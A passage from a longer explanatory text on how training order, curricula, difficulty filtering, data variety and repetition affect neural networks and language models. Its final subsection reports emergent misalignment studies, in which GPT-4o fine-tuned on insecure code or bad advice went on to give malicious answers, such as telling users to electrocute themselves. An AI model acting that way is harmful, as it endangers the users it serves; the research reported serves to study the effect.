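This curve has two valleys. The error is 0.09 at the bottom of the better one, near *w* = −1.04, and 0.69 at the bottom of the other, near *w* = 0.96. Training moves the weight downhill, so a network that starts at 0.5 ends in the worse valley. If the error on the easy examples alone is (*w* + 0.8)², which has one valley, at −0.8, then training on those first takes the weight to −0.8, and training on the full set then takes it to the better valley. But if the valley for the easy examples were at 0.8, the network would still end in the worse valley. When the error on the full set has only one valley, enough training on that set takes the weight to the same place from any starting point, so a curriculum changes only how long training takes.

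### Starting with easy examples

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, suggested that curricula help networks in this way. They compare a curriculum to a continuation method, which first solves a smoothed version of a problem and then gradually restores the detail. Their definition gives each example *z* a weight W between 0 and 1, which depends on the stage of training λ:

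Q_λ(*z*) ∝ W_λ(*z*) × P(*z*)

P is the distribution the learner should eventually master, and Q is the one it trains on at stage λ. For a curriculum, the entropy of Q must rise as λ goes from 0 to 1, and no example's weight may fall. With four equally common examples, starting with two and then adding the others meets both conditions, since the entropy rises from 1 bit to 2. Difficulty isn't part of this definition, so starting with the two hardest examples would also count. Training on easy examples and then only on hard ones would not, although it is called a curriculum in many later experiments.

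In Bengio and colleagues' main test, a network with three hidden layers learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It started with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full range of shapes. Training could last up to 256 passes through the data, and the latest switch they tried, after 128 passes, gave the lowest error. Networks trained with this curriculum had seen more examples in total, so the researchers also trained networks on both sets mixed together, and these did significantly worse.

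Easy examples may also help because they contain fewer mistakes. In a smaller experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 50 points, leaving out any that fell on the wrong side of the ideal boundary. The error on new points was 16.3%, compared with 17.1% when they did not leave such points out. The experiment tested the selection of examples, not their order, and it required knowing the ideal boundary in advance.

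### Thousands of orders for the same images

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image networks to compare different orders of training images. They scored an image as easy if networks trained without it usually classified it correctly. This rate of correct classification is the second term in Feldman's measure of memorisation in section 1. The training set then grew by adding the easiest images first, the hardest first or images in random order. The random order was a control to test whether a growing training set helps by itself.

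On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, none of the three orders was significantly better than ordinary training on the whole set. The best average on CIFAR10 came from a random order. Some schedules looked better than the average ordinary run, but Wu and colleagues had tried 180 schedules for each order. The highest of 180 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so even if all 180 schedules were equally good, the best would score well above average by chance. They therefore compared the best schedule with the best of 180 groups of ordinary runs.

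Networks may follow something like an easy-first curriculum without being given one. Across 142 combinations of network and training method, similar networks learned images in a similar order even when the images were presented at random. Presenting the easy images first hardly changed the order in which networks learned them, but presenting the hard ones first did.

Easy-first training helped in two situations. It gave higher accuracy than ordinary training when Wu and colleagues cut training from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, probably because the network didn't have time to learn the hard images anyway. It also helped by a large margin when between 20% and 80% of the labels were wrong. However, at the 20% and 60% noise levels, the best schedules never included the mislabelled images, so the network benefited from not having to memorise wrong labels rather than from seeing them last.

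### Easy text before hard text

A large language model usually sees each piece of its training text only once, so its training resembles the short runs more than the long ones. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained over 200 language models with text sorted by measures such as vocabulary, length and how well it compresses. Most models with 0.5 billion weights did better early in training if the easy text came first. After 10 billion tokens, they scored about the same as a model trained in random order, or slightly higher.

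In the same experiments, some curricula matched the ordinary model's score in 18–45% fewer steps, although the 45% comes from a model that reached only 99.5% of that score. Using a curriculum as a warm-up before training in random order raised scores by up to 3.5%. Some curricula also changed the mix of training text. One took about a quarter of its text from the hardest tenth of the collection, so its results reflect the choice of text as well as the order.

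Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models for 300 billion tokens on the same text, either in random order or sorted by the age at which people learn its words, by word frequency or by the variety of its verbs. The models went through the same sequence of learning phases in every order and differed only in how long they spent in each phase. Models with up to 160 million weights became unstable late in training when the order was random, but not when the text was sorted. This difference had mostly disappeared at 410 million weights.

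Effects on grammar were uneven. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, while sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at most three" by about 14. Sorting by frequency also put more computer code near the start and more web pages near the end, so Elgaar and Amiri can't say whether difficulty or subject matter was responsible.

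Ordering examples by their effect on the model's training may work better than ordering them by properties of the text. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) sorted examples by their estimated influence on training. Among several schedules tested on models trained with little data, the largest gains over random order were 12.42 percentage points for one type of model and 4.62 for another.

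### When each example counts most

Developers often save their best data for the end of pretraining. Whether this works depends on the learning rate, which usually falls during training.

| When the model sees the mathematics | Average learning rate for it, if the rate falls | If the rate is constant |
|---|---|---|
| Last 10% of training, nothing else | 5% of the maximum | Maximum |
| Last 20% of training, mixed equally with other text | 10% of the maximum | Maximum |

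If the learning rate is falling, starting the mathematics earlier in training doubles the effect that each piece of it has on the weights. If the learning rate is constant, starting earlier brings no such gain, and the non-mathematical text can weaken what the model has learned.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found this reversal in over 250 runs. With a steadily falling learning rate, models predicted mathematics better when it came earlier in training, mixed with web text. With a constant rate, they predicted it best when it all came last. The lowest losses came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics began and reducing it only in the last 10–40% of that stage. The test text came from the same kind of source as the added data, so the results show which schedule best teaches mathematical text, but not which produces the most general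 knowledge.

Similarly, in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding curated text in the final 10% of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had already been falling along a smooth curve. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to find a good position for such data in advance. The method measures a finished model's loss on its own training data and finds the point in training where the data seen has the lowest loss. When the learning rate drops in steps, that point can come well before the end of training.

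When the learning rate falls during training, easy-first order gives the hard examples the smallest updates, and hard-first order gives them the largest. An experiment that changes the order but keeps the same learning-rate schedule may therefore be measuring the effect of update size rather than the effect of order.

### Why the best order differs between tasks

Fine-tuning experiments also disagree about the best order. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (Ding and Ye, 2026) compared three schedules on programming, Sudoku and artificial mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy.

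| Task | Easy to hard | Easy to hard, with half the examples chosen at random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Mathematics | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Ding and Ye explain the differences by how much training on one level of difficulty helps with another. The gradient *g* is the list of slopes that tells training how to change each weight. For a small step on level *j*, the benefit to level *i*, relative to a step on level *i* itself, is

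Re(*i*, *j*) = (*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ) / (*g*ᵢ · *g*ᵢ)

For example, if the gradient is (1, 0) for easy problems and (2, 1) for hard ones, a step on hard problems helps the easy ones twice as much as a step on easy problems would, but a step on easy problems helps the hard ones only 2/5 as much as direct practice. In that case, a learner can safely finish with hard problems alone. A negative ratio would mean that practice on one level makes the other worse.

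In Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles continued to help with the easier ones. In mathematics and programming it helped much less, so the models needed to keep practising easier problems. This difference in transfer explains why pure easy-first training succeeded on Sudoku, but not why a mixed schedule was best for mathematics and random order for programming, since transfer was weak in both. A schedule that adjusted to the measured transfer did better than any of these on all three tasks, at 23.1%, 42.8% and 61.9%.

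Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 mathematics problems in different orders in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*. Putting problems with many reasoning steps first raised one model's score on school mathematics from 62.5% to 70.9%. The same order lowered the other two models' scores on a harder test. Each test had only 512 problems, which gives a score of 60% a standard error of about 2 points, so many of the smaller differences between orders could be due to chance.

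A more direct test of abstraction is whether a curriculum helps models solve harder problems than any they trained on. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained six models on arithmetic and logic puzzles that require combining a known number of steps or statements, then tested them on puzzles that require more. For one small model, reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with one to five steps raised accuracy on problems with at least eleven steps from 3% to 27% when the training problems came in random order, and to 28% when easier ones came first. None of the curricula, including hard-first and mixed ones, gave a consistent advantage over random order, either in reinforcement learning or in training on worked solutions.

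The puzzles seem ideal for a curriculum, since the harder ones reuse the rules of the easier ones. But the models had already learned a great deal before the experiment, and may have needed practice applying the rules more than an introduction to them. Mordig and colleagues compared final accuracy, so a curriculum could still have helped the models learn faster.

### One rule at a time

People often learn better when they practise one thing at a time, even when the same schedule harms a network. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) taught people two rules for sorting pictures of trees. Some practised one rule for a long time before the other, while others practised both in a random mixture. The first group did better on a later test that mixed the rules. Ordinary networks forgot the first rule during long practice on the second,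 as in section 7.

In *Training curricula and structured representations in human and machine learning*, Dekker (2021) found a similar difference when the learner had to combine rules. People benefited from learning the rules one at a time, but ordinary networks didn't. Models with a built-in modular structure responded to the curriculum and handled new cases more like people did. Separate practice may therefore help only a learner that can store the rules separately and combine them later.

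Dekker also found that people learn categories better if they start with typical examples, probably because people perceive and remember things imprecisely. A learner can therefore put an example near the boundary between two categories in the wrong one. This is less likely with a typical example, which is further from the boundary. In other experiments, people learned to make judgments from several clues, and their training affected how they combined the clues. The order of practice can therefore change which rule people adopt as well as how fast they learn.

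### What infants look at

Infants can choose what to look at. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed sequences of simple events to infants aged seven and eight months. They calculated how surprising each event would be to an ideal learner that had seen the events before it. Infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising.

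Suppose, for example, that a toy can appear from any of three boxes and has come from the first box six times in a row. The counting rule in section 5 gives that box a probability of (6 + 1)/(6 + 3) = 7/9, so another appearance there carries 0.4 bits of surprise. Each of the other two boxes has a probability of 1/9, so an appearance from either one carries 3.2 bits.

The experiment shows how infants distribute their attention, not how much they learn. Nobody can tell from looking time alone whether an infant remembers a sequence or has found a pattern in it. Infants may look away from a surprising event because they can't learn from it, or because it takes too much effort to process. Moderate surprise also doesn't guarantee something to learn. Each toss of a fair coin carries 1 bit of surprise, which could fall in the range infants prefer, but watching more tosses doesn't make the next one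 more predictable.

### Learning progress

A rule that favours learning progress avoids the problem with the coin, because it selects material on which the learner's errors are falling. Suppose a pupil has four exercise books and counts her mistakes in two successive sets of 100 attempts.

| Book | Earlier errors | Recent errors | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums without carrying | 1% | 1% | 0 |
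| Sums with carrying | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Long division | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Guessing dice rolls | 83% | 83% | 0 |

A student who always chose the book in which she made the most errors would start with long division. If she ever mastered it, she would turn to predicting dice rolls and stay there. A learning system rewarded for prediction error keeps choosing noise for the same reason. If the student were rewarded for learning progress instead, she would choose sums with carrying, because she would get no reward for the dice or for what she had already mastered.

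Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) used this idea to let a robot choose its own actions, in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The robot predicts the result of an action, carries it out and records the error.
2. It stores the case with similar ones, and splits a group that has become too large.
3. For each group, it subtracts the recent average error from the earlier average.
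4. It usually chooses an action from the group with the largest drop in error, and sometimes chooses at random.

The random choices are needed because progress can start late. The pupil makes no progress in long division until she can subtract, so without occasional attempts she would never find out that she was ready. Even regular attempts may not be enough. The division network in section 4 showed almost no progress on unseen cases for about 100,000 steps before it generalised, and a teacher following this rule would probably have given up on it.

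Short records can make noise look like progress. If the pupil compared ten dice guesses with the previous ten, the difference in accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, nearly as large as her real progress with carrying. With 100 guesses in each set, the standard deviation would fall to about 5 points. But with longer records, she would take longer to notice that she had started or stopped improving.

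Some versions use the size of the change regardless of its direction, so that the learner also returns to things it has begun to forget. This makes the problem with noise worse. With ten guesses in each set, the average "progress" on the dice would then be 13 points.

The rule can also reward memorisation. A network makes steady progress on a fixed set of random labels, as section 2 described, because it stores them one by one. Measuring progress on unseen cases prevents this, since accuracy on unseen random labels never improves.

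### How many game levels are enough?

Computer-generated games let researchers control how many tasks an agent meets and in what order. The best-known collection is Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. It has 16 games, each with practically unlimited levels.

Agents that trained on a few hundred levels generally did much worse on new ones. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI reported that agents needed 500 to 1,000 training levels before they began to generalise. In some games, they needed about 10,000 to do as well on new levels as on the training levels. The number of levels needed depends on the learner and on how much the levels differ, as with the tasks in section 5.

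Adding levels beyond a certain point often improved scores on the training levels too, even though the agent had less practice on each. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large random set contains its own curriculum, because it includes easy levels that an agent can solve early, and what the agent learns there helps with harder ones.

### Choosing the next level

Prioritised level replay makes this curriculum explicit by returning to levels from which the agent still seems to have something to learn. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, score each level by how far the agent's reward differed from what it had expected. They then rank the levels and choose among them with probability

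(1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_staleness

P_score favours levels with a high rank, and P_staleness favours those the agent hasn't visited for a long time, whose scores may be out of date. ρ sets the balance between the two. In the simplest version, P_score is proportional to 1 divided by the rank, so three levels would get 55%, 27% and 18%. The method sped up learning on Procgen and improved performance on new levels. But it relies on a form of prediction error, so a level with random rewards could keep a high score forever.

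A more ambitious approach is to train a second system to design levels. If the designer gets a reward whenever the learner fails, it can build mazes with no exit. PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, adds a partner agent to prevent this. The designer tries to maximise regret, estimated as the partner's reward minus the learner's.

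| Maze | Learner's reward | Partner's reward | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both solve it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It has no exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the partner solves it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It has an exit, but neither finds it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designer therefore has an incentive to build mazes just beyond the learner's ability. The last row shows that the estimate is the same for a maze too hard for both agents and an impossible one, so the quality of the curriculum depends on the learner's partner.

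If each attempt either succeeds or fails, there is a simpler measure. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* has outcomes with variance

*p*(1 − *p*)

The quantity *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate on a level, is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. It is zero for a level that the agent always or never solves. Jia and colleagues use the same quantity to sort mathematics problems.

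Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that the regret estimates in several popular methods tracked the success rate rather than regret, so agents spent much of their time on levels they had already mastered. In a simulated robot-navigation task, these methods did little or no better than training on randomly generated levels. Choosing levels with a high *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate on a level, did better than both.

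Random generation is hard to beat because it takes almost no computation and always includes some variety. If one random level in three is useful, perfect selection could save at most two thirds of the practice. A real method would save less, because it must use some attempts to find out which levels are useful. Selection can save more when useful levels are rare, for instance because most random mazes are trivial or impossible.

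A success rate can also be misleading. A level that depends on a coin toss stays at *p* = 0.5, so it gets the highest score even though the agent has nothing to learn from it. The CoinRun agent in section 8 would have had a success rate close to 1 on its training levels while pursuing the wrong goal, so its score would not have shown that it needed different levels.

### Questions with checkable answers

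The success rate matters particularly when developers train language models by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each question several times. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training uses

(reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Attempts with a positive value become more likely and those with a negative value less likely. If one of eight attempts is right, it gets about 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the question contributes nothing. With *k* attempts, the probability of a mixed result is

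1 − *p*^*k* − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Success rate *p* | Mixed result with 8 attempts | With 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0 or 1 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a batch contains 128 questions. The model almost always solves 64 of them (*p* = 0.99), solves 32 half the time and never solves the other 32. On average, only about 37 questions will give a mixed result. As the model improves, more questions move towards *p* = 1 and the useful share shrinks.

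Difficulty filtering removes questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, since these give no comparison. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept drawing new questions until every question in the batch had both right and wrong answers. Adding this step to their other changes raised the score on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to between two and three of them. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) favoured questions with intermediate success rates. They reported higher scores on mathematics tests and faster training than with ordinary GRPO.

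To fill the batch of 128 in the example with questions that have mixed results, the model would have to attempt about 450 questions. Filtering makes each weight update more useful, but generating the extra attempts can take most of the computing time. Using past success rates to predict which questions will have mixed results reduces the number of extra attempts, but the rates go out of date as the model learns.

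The timing of the filtering also matters. A developer who discards every question that the model fails at the start loses those it could have learned from later. If the model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, it will fail all eight of eight attempts 92% of the time, and the question will look impossible. The opposite mistake is to keep questions only because their results are mixed. A model that guesses at yes-or-no questions will get about half of them right, which makes them look ideal.

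### Faster training or new abilities?

Difficulty filtering can clearly make training more efficient. Whether it leads to more general abilities is much less certain, because most experiments train and test on mathematics. A higher competition score may mean the model has learned a new method, or that it now uses a familiar one more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems when given a few attempts, but the original models solved more when given many. Training had apparently made existing solutions more likely without adding many new ones. This fits the arithmetic above, since a question the model never solves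 produces no signal however often it appears.

Longer training on more varied tasks may extend the range of problems a model can solve. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model this way and reported that it solved some problems that the original model failed even with many attempts. The experiment wasn't designed to isolate the effect of difficulty filtering, so the gain could have come from the length of training or the variety of tasks.

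In the puzzle experiments of Mordig and colleagues, the gains extended to puzzles harder than any in training, but those puzzles followed the same rules as the easier ones. Success on them shows that a model can apply familiar rules for longer, not that it can work out the rules of a new kind of puzzle.

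## Variety and repetition in the training data of language models

Before ordering training text, developers must decide what to include and how often the model should see each part. The usual advice is to make the text diverse, which can mean several things. Suppose a collection contains one biography for each of 100,000 people. A developer could add biographies of other people, retell the same lives in different words, add another domain such as computer code, or add a new task such as answering questions about the people. Retelling the same lives adds no new facts, but it can greatly affect what the model can do with the facts it has.

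### A measure of diversity

Shannon entropy, which section 2 used to measure unpredictability, also measures how evenly a collection is spread over categories. If category *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the collection, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

and 2^H is the effective number of categories, meaning the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy.

| Shares of four domains | Entropy in bits | Effective number of domains |
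|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2 | 4 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 | 2.6 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 1 |

The result depends on what we count as a category. Including five versions of every biography raises the effective number of documents from 100,000 to 500,000 but doesn't change the effective number of people. Entropy also ignores similarity, so an equal mixture of French and Italian text scores the same as an equal mixture of French text and chess games. Random strings score very high, which is the weakness section 2 described.

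### One fact in several wordings

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the effect of rewording using biographies of 100,000 invented people, so that a model could not have learned their details from the internet. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Each biography gave these details in six sentences, always in the same order, and a program picked each sentence from about 50 templates.

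The researchers trained small language models on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then tested the models on the same questions about the other half. The table shows the accuracy for different versions of the biographies.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
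| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The models trained on one biography per person could recite the text almost perfectly. Using larger models and training for up to 1,350 passes through the biographies didn't solve the problem, so a lack of model capacity or training can't explain it.

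The fixed order lets a model predict later facts without using the name. There are 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 possible birth dates, so each belongs to only one or two people, and the birth date and birth city together identify almost everyone. The model reads both before it has to predict the employer. It can therefore learn that someone born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton works at Meta, but this doesn't help it answer a question that gives only the name. The birth date comes straight after the name, and the models correctly answered 33% of the questions about it, a far higher share than for the other facts.

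Shuffling removes this shortcut when it puts the employer first, because the model must then predict the employer from the name alone. With one random order per person, a given fact comes first for one person in six. With five random orders per person, it comes first at least once for about 60% of people.

Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed the explanation with probes, the small classifiers described in section 1. In models trained on one biography in the standard order, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared, when accuracy rose to 100%. After training on five shuffled wordings, probes could identify all six facts almost perfectly before any of them had appeared. In another version, the wording varied but the university always came somewhere before the subject of study, and a probe for the subject did much better after the university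 had appeared.

No rule predicts where an invented person works, so the model has to memorise the employer in every condition. Rewording the biographies changes what the model attaches that fact to. Learning to attach facts to names also generalises across people. When the researchers added reworded biographies for only some people, accuracy improved for those who still had just one biography.

Training on a second task, such as answering questions, can partly replace showing the same facts in new wordings. Models trained from the start on one biography of each person, mixed with questions about half of the people, correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. But questions made up 80% of the entries in this mixture, a much larger share than in ordinary training text.

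### Text written by models

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a language model to reword important but rare documents before pretraining. A small model is good enough, because it only has to restate facts that are already in the documents.

Text that a model writes without a source document is more likely to lose variety. Suppose a phrase appears in one in 10,000 sentences, and a model that has learned every frequency exactly writes 10,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. If each new model trains only on 10,000 sentences from the previous one, the phrase has an 84% chance of disappearing by the tenth round, and no later model can recover it. This loss happens by chance alone, even if every model learns the frequencies in its training data exactly. Rewarding predictable text makes the loss worse, as the repetitive GPT-2 output in section 2 showed.

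Keeping the original text in the mixture prevents phrases from disappearing completely. Rewording has a similar safeguard because the source documents supply varied facts. But a model that reworded everything in the same style would add little variety in wording, however many versions it wrote.

### How many passes are worthwhile?

Developers may run out of new text and have to reuse old text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly, while the computation used to train models grows exponentially.

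Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much repeated text is worth. They express its value as the amount of fresh text that would lead to the same loss:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats (passes minus one). R* is a constant that sets how fast the value declines, and was found to be about 15. The table applies the formula.

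| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| 40 | 14.9 × U |
| Unlimited | 16 × U |

Training a language model on the same text four times is almost as good as training it once on four times as much text. A model with 8.7 billion weights, trained for four passes through 44 billion tokens, had a loss on new text only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one pass through 178 billion tokens.

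The formula overestimates how well models perform after many passes over the data. It implies that extra passes can become useless but never harmful, yet models trained for 44 passes began to get worse on new text partway through training.

Muennighoff and colleagues also found that, when text is scarce, slightly more of any extra computation should go to additional passes over the data than to a larger model. In one test with 25 billion distinct tokens, a model with 27% fewer weights and more passes had a lower loss than one whose size followed the usual formula. Adding Python code helped as much as having up to twice as many tokens, even when the tests involved only ordinary language.

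### Repetition in mathematical tasks

For language models, repeated text is at best nearly as good as fresh text. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (Charton and Kempe, 2024), however, reports mathematical tasks on which repeated examples work better than fresh ones. In one, small transformers had to multiply two numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after dividing the product by 67. Every model trained on 600 million examples, counting repeats, but the number of distinct examples varied.

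| Distinct examples | Average uses of each | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% |
| New examples throughout | About 1 | 3.0% |

A model can score 3% by always answering 0, so the models that saw only new examples had learned nothing. With 10 million examples or fewer, the models overfitted. The averages also hide large differences between runs. With 50 million examples, 7 of 25 models mastered the task and most of the others got about half of the answers right.

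Not every training example needs to be repeated. In Charton and Kempe's "two-set training", a small random set of S examples supplies a share *p* of the training, and a much larger set supplies the rest. Over T training examples, each member of the small set appears about *p*T/S times.

Researchers trained models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both, and counted how many divisors from 1 to 100 each model learned to recognise. For some models, a quarter of the training consisted of 50,000 examples repeated about 3,000 times each, and the rest consisted of new examples. These models learned 67 divisors on average, while models that saw only new examples learned 25.

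Choosing the repeated examples carefully, for instance by favouring easy ones, brought little or no improvement over choosing them at random, so the benefit doesn't come from a curriculum of the kind in section 10. The benefit disappeared when each small batch of training examples came entirely from one set or the other.

It remains unclear why repetition helps here. The chance correlations in small samples described in section 4 may be part of the reason. In the 2026 experiments in that section, smaller datasets also helped mainly on tasks with an exact rule. Charton and Kempe suggest that two-set training could help with fine-tuning language models, but they didn't test this. They also note that Hernandez and colleagues reported in 2022 that repeating part of the training text harmed language models with up to 800 million weights.

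### When to repeat and when to reword

Differences between the tests probably explain why 3,000 repeats of an arithmetic problem were helpful while 1,350 repeats of a biography left a model unable to answer questions. New multiplication problems have the same form as those in training and can all be solved with one rule, whereas questions about a person have a different form from the biography. Repeating the biography word for word only strengthens a connection that the model can't use to answer those questions.

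Training data for a model that has to recall facts should include each fact many times, in different sentences. If a task follows a rule, exact repeats may help the model learn the rule, provided there are enough distinct examples to prevent overfitting. When a developer runs out of new general text, a few extra passes over the existing text are a reasonable substitute.

### Choosing the mixture automatically

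Developers also have to decide how much text to take from each domain. They can try different mixtures on small models, but this takes extra computation and the best mixture for a small model may not suit a large one.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Data Optimization*, adjust the mixture while the model trains. Their method, ADO, fits a curve to the loss on each domain *k*:

L_k(*n*) = ε_k + β_k × *n*^(−α_k)

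where *n* is the amount of training so far, ε_k is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, and α_k is the rate of improvement. The slope of this curve shows how much the model should gain from the next piece of data. ADO gives each domain a preference proportional to

μ_k × λ_k × α_k × (L_k − ε_k)

Here μ_k is the domain's share of the whole collection. λ_k is higher if the model has recently trained on a lot of the domain, because an improvement on a domain it has hardly trained on probably comes from data in other domains.

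Suppose three domains have the same μ and λ.

| Domain | Current loss | Final loss ε | Rate α | α × (loss − ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Computer code | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Random passwords | 6.0 | 6.0 | – | 0 |

A method that favoured the domain with the highest loss would choose the passwords, like the pupil in section 10 who ends up guessing dice rolls. ADO's preferences would be 60% web text and 40% code. It averages its preferences over time to keep the mixture stable, and it gives every domain at least about 1%.

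Jiang and colleagues compared ADO with two simple mixtures on seven language tests. One, the natural mixture, takes data from each domain in proportion to its size, and the other takes equal amounts from every domain.

| Mixture | Average score, 124 million weights | Average score, 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 45.7% | 55.7% |
| Natural | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| ADO | 47.0% | 59.0% |

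Giving every domain an equal share maximises entropy over domains, yet this mixture did worst at both model sizes. The gap was much larger for the bigger model, which trained on about eight times as much text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that equal shares harmed the smaller model less because its training was too short to repeat the small domains many times.

ADO beat the natural mixture by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, but it added just 0.4% to the training time of the larger model. Models trained with ADO were slightly worse than those trained on the natural mixture at predicting new text from the original collection, but better on two more heavily filtered collections of web text.

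Finzi and colleagues later measured the epiplexity, or extractable structure, of the data in these runs and found that it was higher with ADO than with the natural mixture. Jiang worked on both papers. The result partly follows from the method, because ADO favours domains on which the loss is falling fast, and favouring them tends to raise section 2's estimate of epiplexity. The higher epiplexity shows that ADO does roughly what its designers intended, but one comparison isn't enough to establish that the extra structure caused the higher scores.

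### Narrow training with broad effects

Broader generalisation is sometimes unwanted, although most of this research treats it as better. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), its answers included instructions for users to electrocute themselves and suggestions to use violence to make quick money.

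*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational, so the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The model had apparently learned something from what the answers implied about whoever was giving them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and also obtained it with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then varied the share of bad answers while keeping the total at 6,000 examples. With health advice, 25% was enough to cause misalignment in other areas, whereas insecure code had only a mild effect at 75%.

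They attribute the effect to the characters that a model learns to imitate during pretraining. The fine-tuning rewards bad advice on cars, and imitating an ill-intentioned character makes such advice more likely, but it also affects answers on every other subject. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o's internal activity that was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

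Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model switches completely to a new character. They used the model's internal representations from before fine-tuning to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning prompts. The less similar a prompt was, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A complete change of character would have affected dissimilar prompts as well.

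As with the biographies, the form of the examples also affected where the model used what it had learned. Bad medical advice caused much less misalignment when Li and colleagues rewrote it as computer code without changing the content, probably because the test questions were more like requests for advice than like programming tasks.

The two explanations may be partly compatible. Wang and colleagues found several relevant features, and training on insecure code produced a different pattern of bad behaviour than training on bad advice did. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, datasets and training methods.

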